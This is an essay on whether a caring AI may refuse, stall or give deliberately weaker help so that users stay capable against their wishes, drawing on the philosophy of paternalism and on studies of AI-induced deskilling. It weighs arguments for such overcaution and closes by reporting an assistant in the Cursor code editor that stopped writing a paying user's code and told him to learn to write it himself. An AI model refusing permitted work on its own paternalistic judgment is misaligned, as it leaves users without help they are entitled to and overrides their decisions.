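# Whether a Caring AI May Withhold Help to Keep People Capable Against Their Wishes

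## The question and the ideas it rests on

People lose abilities they stop using. When an AI system takes over a task, its user loses the practice that kept her good at it, so an AI that cares about its users may have a reason to refuse some of the work they ask for. Whether it may do so against their wishes is partly a question of AI design and partly one of paternalism, which philosophers have debated since John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

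Suppose a competent adult asks an AI to manage all her money and paperwork, including her bills, tax return, insurance, pension and letters from the bank. She says she does not want to learn any of it. The AI could do the work well, but it predicts that within a few years she would be unable to check the work, do it herself or judge someone else's offer to do it. Suppose also, for now, that the prediction is right, the request is lawful and nobody else depends on her finances.

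The AI may have a duty to keep her capable of managing her own affairs. It also has a duty to do what she asks, and in this case it cannot fully honour both.

The case is easy to imagine because AI can already pay bills, move money and make financial decisions for people, according to Scripps News' *Would you trust AI to control your money?* (2026). PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026) describes Rowan, an agent from the personal finance company Rocket Money, which texts customers when it finds a way to save and then acts on it. According to CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, such agents become more capable the more access their users give them. That gives people a reason to hand over everything at once.

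The prediction is plausible too. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, review research on people who work with decision-support software. Financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do the tasks unaided. Auditors who had mainly used audit support systems did audit tasks worse than colleagues of similar experience. These were trained people whose jobs gave them a reason to keep their skills, and the woman in the case has neither their training nor a wish to stay skilled. Checking the AI's work is also hard. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems mostly lack the warning signs that help users of other machines notice a fault, so a person who knows little about the subject has almost no way to spot one.

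*Withholding* means not giving help that someone has asked for and that the AI could give. The AI may refuse outright, offer only hints, delay, or hand over deliberately weaker work. A *capacity* is an ability that a person can exercise without the AI, and a *competence-preserving duty* would be a duty of the AI to act so that people keep capacities they would otherwise lose by relying on it. An AI could try to meet such a duty without withholding help, by explaining each decision as it went or keeping records that would let a stranger take over the work. But explanations won't preserve the user's capacities if she doesn't read them, and she has more or less said that she won't.

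### Paternalism

The natural complaint against withholding is that it is paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions under which X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, Z:

1. Z, or its omission, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does so without Y's consent.
3. X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

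The mention of omissions matters because an AI that withholds help mostly leaves things undone. The first condition requires interference with her liberty or autonomy, and it is debatable whether leaving her tax return undone counts. The consent condition is more clearly met, because she asked for the work and has not agreed to go without it. Dworkin reads this condition broadly enough to cover people who don't know what someone is doing to them, so an AI that secretly did her accounts badly, hoping she would start to read them, would also meet it.

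Under the condition about reasons, the same refusal can be paternalistic or not, depending on why the AI refuses. If it declines to sign her tax return because the law requires her own signature, the refusal isn't paternalistic. If it declines so that she will learn to read a tax return, the condition is met. The condition is harder to apply when the reasons are mixed. A developer might want users to stay capable for their own sake and also want fewer lawsuits, and Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strong for such cases.

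Calling the withholding of help paternalistic doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Dworkin prefers a definition of paternalism that makes no moral judgment, so that people can agree that an act is paternalistic and still disagree about whether it was right. On Mill's view, the label does bring a burden of proof, which falls on whoever interferes when the person is an adult of sound mind, and on whoever objects to the interference when the person is a child. In the money-and-paperwork case, the burden therefore falls on the AI or the people who built it.

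Philosophers who think paternalism is sometimes permissible disagree about when, and one disagreement is between *soft* and *hard* paternalists. Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would, at least sometimes, stop him anyway. In this case, soft paternalism lets the AI hold off until the woman has heard and understood the forecast, and then requires it to do the bills. Hard paternalism would allow it to keep refusing even after she has understood everything.

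*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) applies a version of the soft position to AI design. It proposes that an AI looking after someone's brain data should warn about a risky request or suggest a less invasive option, then proceed once the user shows "genuine understanding". How soft this rule is depends on how demanding the test is. If the woman only has to grasp that she will become unable to check her accounts, she can pass in a minute. If she has to show that she can follow the accounts, she must learn exactly what she declined to learn, and the rule becomes a hard one in practice. After five years she will also know less about what she is delegating than she did on the first day, which gives even a soft paternalist some ground for asking her again.

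*Weak* and *strong* paternalism differ over what kind of mistake justifies interference. A weak paternalist would interfere only with means that are likely to defeat the person's own ends, for example by making someone wear a seatbelt if they really prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also interfere with mistaken ends, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really prefers the feel of the wind to safety. Suppose the woman wants financial security most, and thinks total delegation is the safest way to get it. If she is wrong about that, weak paternalism gives the AI a reason to hold back. If she instead wants a life without paperwork, and accepts that she will become dependent, only a strong paternalist can object.

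This distinction is different from the one between soft and hard paternalism. A driver may know the accident statistics, prefer safety and still leave his seat belt unfastened. Because he is fully informed, a soft paternalist must leave him alone, but a paternalist who is both weak and hard may buckle him in. The woman could be in his position if she values security, believes the forecast and hands everything over because she is tired that day. The argument for withholding help looks much stronger in her case than in the case of a woman who has thought about it and has other things to do with her life. An AI may be unable to tell from a single request which of the two women it is dealing with.

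### Two senses of autonomy

Both sides of the conflict can appeal to autonomy, because the word has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports four that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. The important contrast here is between the right to decide and the ability to decide well.

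The ability comes in degrees and includes self-control, logical aptitude, a good memory and whatever else a person needs to carry out her own plans. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, many philosophers hold that people have the right because of their potential for self-government or their dignity as persons, not because they have developed the ability. On that view, the woman keeps her full right to run her financial life even if she becomes bad at it. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls the right to decide "sovereignty", but he contrasts it with non-alienation rather than competence, so his distinction does not quite match the one needed here.

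If the AI does what she asks, it respects her right to decide but lets her ability to decide well about money wither. If it withholds help, it may protect that ability but overrides the right. Dworkin describes a familiar argument for this kind of interference: restricting someone's autonomy in the short run can advance it in the long run. Mill's case against letting people contract into slavery is essentially this argument. The argument weighs autonomy now against autonomy later, but in the money-and-paperwork case she gives up a decision that was hers to make and later gains a skill. The comparison with slavery is also weaker than it looks, because a slave loses the right to decide, whereas the woman can dismiss the AI whenever she likes, though she may lose the ability to tell when she should.

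How bad that is depends on which skill is lost. Buijsman and colleagues do not see every loss as a problem. A programmer who becomes worse at writing code alone, but writes better code with an assistant than before, may have lost nothing that matters, and people often depend on a technology in one task to pursue their larger goals more freely. They worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions, or control over their own values, than about coding or mental arithmetic. Handling money and paperwork involves both kinds of ability. Filling in a form is close to arithmetic, but deciding how much to save, or what risks to take with a pension, is close to deciding how to live. If there is a competence-preserving duty, it ought to weigh more for those decisions than for the forms.

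Research on AI assistants does not always distinguish the right to decide from the ability to decide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, uses the category "autonomy preservation" both for replies that preserve the user's decision-making authority and for replies in which the AI declines to decide for her. There may be no difference between the two for someone who wants help with a hard choice, but they conflict for the woman in the case. Her authority includes the authority to hand decisions over, so an AI that declines to make them overrules her.

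Written standards for AI behaviour can diverge for the same reason. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a template specification (a document describing how a model should behave) that tells the model to make risks clear and then respect the person's choice. It calls withholding help on the assumption that someone cannot handle it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, has a scoring dimension called "Encourage Learning". An assistant loses seven points for giving a final answer or complete solution, and four for failing to ask guiding questions. These deductions are sensible when the user is a pupil, but applied to the woman's tax return, they would penalise the assistant for finishing the job she gave it.

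### What an alignment target is

We can't say what a well-aligned AI would do in this case until we specify what it is supposed to be aligned with. This is its *alignment target*, the thing it is built to serve, such as its user's instructions, preferences or welfare. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats alignment as a property that a system has only relative to a specified target. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that one must also say for whom the system is aligned, and to what degree.

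Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of encoding values in an AI so that it reliably acts on them from the normative problem of choosing which values to encode. He asks whether an AI should do what its user intends or what is good for the user. An AI that pays the woman's bills for ten years without comment is perfectly aligned with her instructions, but it is misaligned with her welfare if losing her capacities leaves her worse off overall. Technical skill cannot settle which kind of alignment to aim for. Current practice doesn't settle it either, since *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target* describes instruction-following as only one target of today's systems, though possibly the strongest factor in their training.

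Choosing a target leaves other problems unsolved. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* distinguishes the normative problem of what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what actions will lead to, and from the dynamic problem that arises when the target changes over time. All three arise in the woman's case. The AI has to guess whether her "I don't want to learn this" is a settled view or a mood, and its forecast about her skills could be wrong. Its work will also change her. After some years of delegation, she may want independence less because she has grown used to doing without it, and an AI that serves her preferences would then be serving preferences it helped to produce.

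### Whether it works, whether it is permissible, and who may order it

Arguments about withholding tend to run together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

Whether withholding help keeps people capable is an empirical question. The evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI does not show that they keep those skills when an AI refuses to help. The woman might learn to do her taxes, but she might instead hire an accountant or switch to an AI that will do them, in which case the refusal would waste her time without preserving any skill.

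Whether an AI may withhold help is a moral question, and showing that withholding works does not settle it. Suppose an AI refuses to manage a woman's money, and she learns to manage it well herself. The AI has still made her spend her evenings on something she had decided not to do. But if the only justification for refusing was the benefit to her, and she doesn't benefit, then the refusal was unjustified.

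Authority concerns who may order the AI to withhold help. The woman might tell the AI to make her do the budget every January, and few people would object. That does not mean the AI may impose the same rule by its own judgement, its developer may impose it on every customer, or a government may require it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues for AI that actively supports human flourishing, and makes a similar distinction between "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. It also allows that some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, as the woman has said fairly clearly that she does.

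## Whether withholding help keeps people capable, and what it costs them

The case for withholding help assumes that people lose abilities, or never gain them, when an AI does their work, and that they keep those abilities when it withholds help. Researchers have tested the first assumption many times since 2024, but have seldom tested the second. Comparing people who had an AI with people who had none is enough to test the first. Testing the second requires comparing how well people manage alone after an AI either did their work or could have done it but didn't.

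### Learning with an AI that gives answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment close to that one, with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, some pupils practised with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and the rest used only traditional resources. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

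*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such studies, reports that during practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor pupils showed no detectable deficit.

This is the most direct evidence that withholding answers can protect learning. But the protection was modest, since pupils who got hints did only about as well as they would have without AI. The tools also differed in more than whether they gave answers. GPT Base was right only 51 per cent of the time, according to the psychology news site PsyPost, and pupils copied its mistakes onto their practice sheets, so some of the harm may have come from getting wrong answers rather than from being given answers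 at all.

Those copied mistakes also bear on withholding by deliberately weaker work. GPT Base did weak work by accident, and the pupils mostly didn't check.

Adults learning on the job can lose out in the same way. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for the programming language Python, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution, and half worked without AI. On a quiz that everyone then took without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because the people without AI had run into and fixed more errors. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on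 average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured whether people keep trying as well as whether they succeed. They ran three randomised trials with 1,222 paid online participants in the United States. Some worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others did the same problems without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the skip rate measured how often people gave up.

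| Trial | People analysed | Solved unaided, after using AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first fractions trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone before anyone had access to the AI. The gap in solve rates shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Wrong answers from the assistant can't explain the remaining gap, because the researchers had given it the solutions in advance.

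People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so these trials mostly show missed practice and less willingness to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fast assistant changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Either process could matter a great deal over years, but the trials tested people immediately, so they don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

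### How much depends on what people ask for

In the second fractions trial, 61 per cent of the participants who had AI said they used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent. All these groups had done about equally well before the AI was available.

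Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern when they used screen recordings to sort the programmers with AI by how they had used it. Four who simply pasted in its code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, and two who let it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are too small to prove much by themselves. Participants in both studies also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints might have learned more anyway.

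The same difference helps to explain a trial with the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool, and about 70 per cent of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

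Most of these students had used the AI to explain things. Only 9 per cent of the AI users had mainly used it to do the work for them, and a week later the unaided essays of this group were no better than those of students without access. The time limit probably mattered too. Students with and without AI spent the same time learning on average, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. An assistant that lets people stop early might have a different effect.

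*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports another trial without a loss. People worked on a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Earlier AI use did not detectably harm anyone's answers, and it slightly improved those of people with less education.

So the effect of AI help on people's capacities seems to depend on the kind of help. Handing over a whole task seems to deprive people of the learning they would have got from doing it, while asking for explanations often doesn't and sometimes helps them learn. The woman who wants her money and paperwork managed is asking to hand over whole tasks, which is the kind of help with the worst record on learning.

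### Whether the loss lasts

Few of these studies tested anyone more than a week later, and those that did mostly suggest a loss. Fan describes a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote code with AI and 26 without it. Those without AI did better on both the immediate and the later retention quizzes. By the later quiz, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the others. This difference may not mean much, because people tend not to remember what they didn't write, and a programmer can be good at the job without remembering last week's code.

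The largest study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), was observational. It used 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they must work on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3 per cent for high-school students, and there was no change for ten-year-olds.

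The researchers then looked at placement tests. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, though the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85 per cent. Nobody recorded which students used AI, but it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the student body that would make students worse at word problems only in supervised tests.

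### Skills people already have

Most of these people were trying to gain an ability, whereas the forecast about the woman is partly that she will lose abilities she presumably has today, such as paying a bill and reading a bank letter. Fan distinguishes people who are still developing an ability from people who already have it and use AI to exercise it. Nearly all the controlled studies are about the first group.

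The best-known evidence about established skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, on 1,443 patients, and compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The medical news service HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, and reports that AI exposure still predicted lower detection after accounting for patients' age and sex.

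Other researchers have disputed what this means. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections:

- The study covered only nineteen endoscopists.
- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find.
- The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument.
- The number of growths found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and neither did detection of advanced ones, which is odd if the doctors had really become less skilled.

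The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that before-and-after comparisons can document a decline but cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, case mix or longer trends. It proposes introducing a tool to teams in random order, so that teams with and without it can be compared over the same months.

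Whether the doctors lost skill or just made less effort matters a lot in deciding whether to withhold help. A doctor who has merely grown used to the AI's help may recover as soon as it is permanently removed, but one who can no longer recognise a flat growth needs retraining. The Polish doctors also continued to do some colonoscopies without the AI, which made it possible to measure their unaided performance. If their skill did decline, this regular practice was not enough to prevent it, which weakens the idea that an AI could keep people capable by occasionally refusing to help.

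There is some evidence that established skill protects people. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps an expert learns from a good draft because she can see why it is good. The woman in the case is closer to the junior lawyers.

### Whether holding back helps

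Of the ways to withhold help, hints have the most evidence behind them, from the Turkish pupils and, more weakly, from the adults who chose to ask for hints about fractions. But hints don't always work on beginners. A hint about pension contributions, for example, is of little use to someone who doesn't know what those are. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which some got AI feedback telling them what to change and others got only prompts to reflect. The odds that students would revise their work were about three times higher with the direct feedback, and a mixture of the two did better still. Novices who got only the prompts often didn't know what to do with them.

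No participant in these trials was refused help outright. The closest comparison is a control group that never had AI, but those participants didn't expect an assistant to do the task, so they couldn't be disappointed when it didn't. The people who lost their AI halfway through are in some ways a better match for a user whose assistant has always done the paperwork and one day declines. They gave up more often than people who had never had help, at least on the first set of fractions and on reading. In the later trials, the researchers also removed a sidebar from the control groups' screens, so the change of screen alone doesn't explain the difference. If this finding holds for longer use, an AI that intends to withhold help would do better to start early, because by the time it has good evidence that someone has become dependent, that person may already be more likely to abandon the task.

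An AI can also teach people without doing the task for them. In another trial that Fan reviews, 968 people practised writing empathic messages while an AI evaluated their attempts, and they improved by nearly a full standard deviation, which is a large effect. But this approach depends on people being willing to write the messages themselves.

### What it costs, and how people react

The most obvious effect of withholding help is that work takes longer. On one task in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average and students with it for 5.9. Work may also go unfinished. Every programmer with AI in the Trio study finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. Participants lose nothing by leaving a task in an experiment unfinished, but someone who doesn't finish a tax return can be fined. An AI that considers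 only the skill its user might gain ignores that risk.

Some users have nowhere else to turn. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined those in which people relied heavily on the AI in daily life. In roughly a quarter of them, other support was absent, estranged or openly rejected. A refusal that prompts one person to ask a relative for help may leave another with no help at all.

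In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that forced people to think for themselves when an AI was advising them. People followed wrong advice less often with these interfaces, but disliked using them. Although the study is old and concerned advice on single decisions, nothing in the newer work suggests that people have come to like being made to think in this way.

Ratings of real conversations suggest the same. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. It assessed each for "disempowerment potential", the chance that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average.

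But ratings were well below average when a conversation contained signs that someone had acted on the AI's words against their own values, often with open regret. Ratings were above average when there were signs that someone had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. A developer who trains an AI on ratings will therefore learn about the harms people notice and miss the others.

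People are unlikely to notice when they lose a skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI help and then without it, while 100 others never had help. The first group did not reliably play better alone than the second, but they rated their own unaided success more highly. People who feel competent have little reason to welcome an AI that withholds help to keep them capable.

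The ratings are still weak support for withholding. They cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a refusal. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They also didn't measure lost skill. Like Buijsman and colleagues, they don't treat every loss of skill as a problem. They count a loss as disempowering only if the person used the skill to see the world accurately, judge it or act on her values.

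People may accept milder interference. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied how 305 people responded to AI assistants that showed different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted what the study calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action, even where they didn't see it as reducing their autonomy. This is mildly encouraging for an AI that would warn the woman before taking over. But the study was about assistants that do too much without asking, so it doesn't show how people feel about one that does too little when asked. Its use of "soft paternalism" also may not match what philosophers mean by the term.

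### People who do not want to learn

The Turkish pupils were at school to learn mathematics, and whatever they thought of GPT Tutor, they had an exam coming that their teacher expected them to pass. The programmers had agreed to learn Trio for 150 dollars. An AI that withholds answers from such people holds them to a purpose they already have or have at least accepted. The woman with the paperwork has no such purpose, and none of these trials tested what happens when an AI refuses to do something for adults who have declined to learn it. The results are a better guide to what happens when people switch on a learning mode themselves than to cases like hers.

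Her capacity is also harder to measure than an exam score. Managing money for life includes noticing in the ninth year that a fee has doubled, and knowing which letters she can't ignore. Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, which lasts after a delay and carries over to new conditions. Even the 45-day test covers only a short delay for a skill she needs for life. She will do her tax return once a year, so an AI that refused to do it for her might give her one evening of practice a year, and nobody has shown that so little practice keeps anyone competent.

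Someone who is refused help by one AI may also turn to another. Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people from using AI even when they were paying them to do without it. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants in the group without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25 per cent did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. An AI that declines to pay someone's bills cannot watch her screen to check whether she opens another chatbot, and few people would want it to.

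If she does switch, she may end up worse off than if the first AI had done the work, because the new one might not explain its decisions or keep usable records. Everyone an AI refuses loses something, but only those who then do the task themselves often enough to stay good at it get the intended benefit. The trials do not show how many people who have said they don't want to learn would do that.

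## When refusing a request is paternalistic

An AI that declines to manage the woman's money seems to leave her as free as she was before she asked. She can still handle her bank account and taxes herself or pay someone else to do it. If paternalism has to interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, as Dworkin's first condition requires, it isn't obvious that the AI's refusal is paternalistic.

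Dworkin thinks interference with liberty is the trickiest of his conditions to pin down, and his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases that show why. A father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the child's interests. A wife hides her sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband can't take them. Both act for someone else's good without that person's consent. But the child had no legal claim to the money, so Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty, and he leaves the wife's case open. If the woman asking the AI for help has no claim to it, she is in much the same position as the child.

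The philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed an account in 2000 that doesn't need interference. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, quotes her definition, which has four parts. A acts paternalistically towards B when:

1. A aims to have, or to avoid, an effect on B or on something B is entitled to control.
2. A's judgement or agency takes the place of B's.
3. The action concerns B's own interests, or matters that legitimately lie within B's control.
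4. A acts because she regards her own judgement or agency on those matters as in some respect better than B's, or likely to be.

On this account, it is wrong to put your own will in place of another person's because you think yours is superior, when the matter is hers to decide. People can do that by refusing to help. Hausman gives an example, which he says echoes one of Shiffrin's, of a student, Martha, who won't help her classmate Mary with a maths problem because she thinks Mary had better work it out alone. Mary is as free as before, but Martha has still acted paternalistically. Hausman says the same of conservatives who would cut unemployment insurance because they think it harms the unemployed by discouraging work.

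Martha's time is her own, and Mary has no more right to it than the child had to the inheritance, so Martha may refuse because she is tired. But her actual reason is a view about how Mary should learn maths, which is Mary's business, so it is not enough to reply that Martha decides only what she herself does. People tend to resent this kind of refusal more than a plain "I'm busy", even though both leave them with the same unsolved problem. An account based only on liberty does not easily explain this difference.

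So Shiffrin's account seems the better guide to whether a refusal is paternalistic, though the amount of interference still matters to how serious it is. Cornell would dispute the point about interference. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, he argues that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is wrong, because it implies that someone can't make good judgements for herself, and that a more coercive act can be less objectionable than a gentler one. He is probably right that a more coercive act isn't always more insulting. But if the AI's refusal makes the woman miss the tax deadline, she has a complaint that she wouldn't have if it had only insulted her.

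### From forced choice to forced effort

Sunstein (2014) argues in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* that it can be paternalistic to make people choose for themselves when they would rather not, even though many people who dislike paternalism want institutions to let people choose. For example, an employer might require new staff to pick a retirement plan instead of enrolling them in one. Some of the staff may prefer not to choose because they are busy, expect to get it wrong, find the subject dull or upsetting, or don't want the responsibility.

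The usual arguments against paternalism apply to these people too. Mill thought that ordinary people know their own situation far better than outsiders do. If so, an employee who believes a specialist would choose his retirement plan better than he would is presumably the best judge of that. He also exercises his autonomy when he hands the decision over, so an employer who insists that he choose, because choosing is good for him, overrides his choice for his own good. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". He points out that in some marriages one spouse manages the money by default, and that people are often better off deferring to others. The woman wants roughly the same arrangement with an AI.

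Sunstein's argument is about choices, but most of what the user wants to avoid is work. His argument would apply almost unchanged if she asked the AI to sort out her pension and it listed the available funds and told her to pick one, on the grounds that people ought to make such decisions themselves.

Now suppose she says she'll take whatever most people take, and the AI answers that it will fill in the forms only after she has told it how she feels about six kinds of investment risk. Sunstein discusses similar cases in which people must choose in order to get something else, such as having to state a preference about organ donation before getting a driving licence. He finds such conditions strongly coercive when people can't easily do without what they are asking for.

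Finally, suppose she answers all six questions, and the AI still won't fill in the forms but offers to coach her through them. She has nothing left to decide, so the AI is only making her do the work.

Sunstein argues that forcing people to choose can be paternalistic, and most of his argument also applies to forcing them to do a task themselves. People avoid effort for the same reasons that they avoid choices, and a woman who asks an AI to fill in a form knows better than anyone how else she could spend the evening. Sunstein allows that some delegations look like giving up freedom, as when people hand over their vote, their religious convictions or the choice of a spouse. That could be a reason to force people to choose, but it is no reason to make her fill in the form, because she gives up no authority over anything by delegating it.

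However, an employer that runs a pension scheme has to decide what happens to staff who say nothing, and it controls their access to the scheme. A helper who declines to do some work may have no such control. So the argument applies fully to the AI only if the woman has some claim on its help or can't easily get help elsewhere.

Sunstein thinks required choosing may be the right form of coercion where it is important that people learn and develop their own preferences, and where it doesn't make errors more likely or larger. He grants that people may avoid a choice because they give too much weight to the short-term burden of learning and too little to its long-term benefit. For those who reject paternalism, he says, this is usually a reason to give people better information and still let them decline to choose. He also sees no general reason to think that people are especially prone to error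 when they decide to delegate. Since people tend to be overconfident, those who doubt their own ability may even be unusually likely to be right.

Sunstein still calls it paternalistic when an institution makes people choose so that they become self-sufficient and show initiative, although Mill's own defence of liberty relies partly on the same idea. Sunstein's longer essay *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) bases the final judgement largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. By that test, making a beginner do her own tax return is hard to justify, because for the first few years she will probably make more mistakes than a competent AI, and some of them will cost her money.

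### Claims, alternatives and motives

Whether the woman has a claim on the AI's help depends partly on what its maker has told her. If she pays a monthly fee for an assistant that the company advertises for doing paperwork, a refusal withholds something she has bought, and her case no longer resembles the child's. Her claim is weaker if the chatbot is free and its maker never offered help with taxes. It is stronger again if the chatbot has done her taxes for four years and she has arranged her life around that. On Shiffrin's account, the refusal is paternalistic in all these cases, but where she has paid, she can also complain that the company hasn't provided what she paid for.

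A refusal limits a person less when she can easily get help elsewhere. In Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, a friend refuses, out of concern, to drive him to the corner shop for cigarettes. The friend limits his options, but presumably he can walk. Someone who can open another assistant in a minute is in a similar position. If every major assistant follows the same policy, or if she has nobody else to ask, the refusal comes close to denying her the help altogether.

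Sunstein, like Dworkin, thinks that whether an act is paternalistic depends on its motive. He doesn't count it as paternalism when a government makes drivers decide about organ donation, because the aim is to protect other people. Motives can also be mixed, as Martha's would be if she also wanted to save herself some trouble. For such cases, Hausman mentions a possible test, which is that a policy is paternalistic only if it would have gone ahead for the paternalistic reason alone.

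An AI has fewer non-paternalistic reasons than Martha to refuse, since it doesn't get tired or give up an evening. Its developer may have some, such as computing costs or the fear of lawsuits. Hausman's test is easier to run on software than on a student, because the developer could tell the model that cost and liability don't matter and see whether it still refuses to do the woman's accounts.

It can be hard to tell why an AI assistant refused a request, as a case involving Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, shows. In March 2025, a programmer trying the paid version reported on Cursor's user forum that the assistant had stopped after writing roughly 800 lines of code for a racing game. It told the programmer to write the rest of the logic without its help, in order to understand the program and be able to maintain it. It added that generating code for people can make them dependent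 and reduce their chances to learn.

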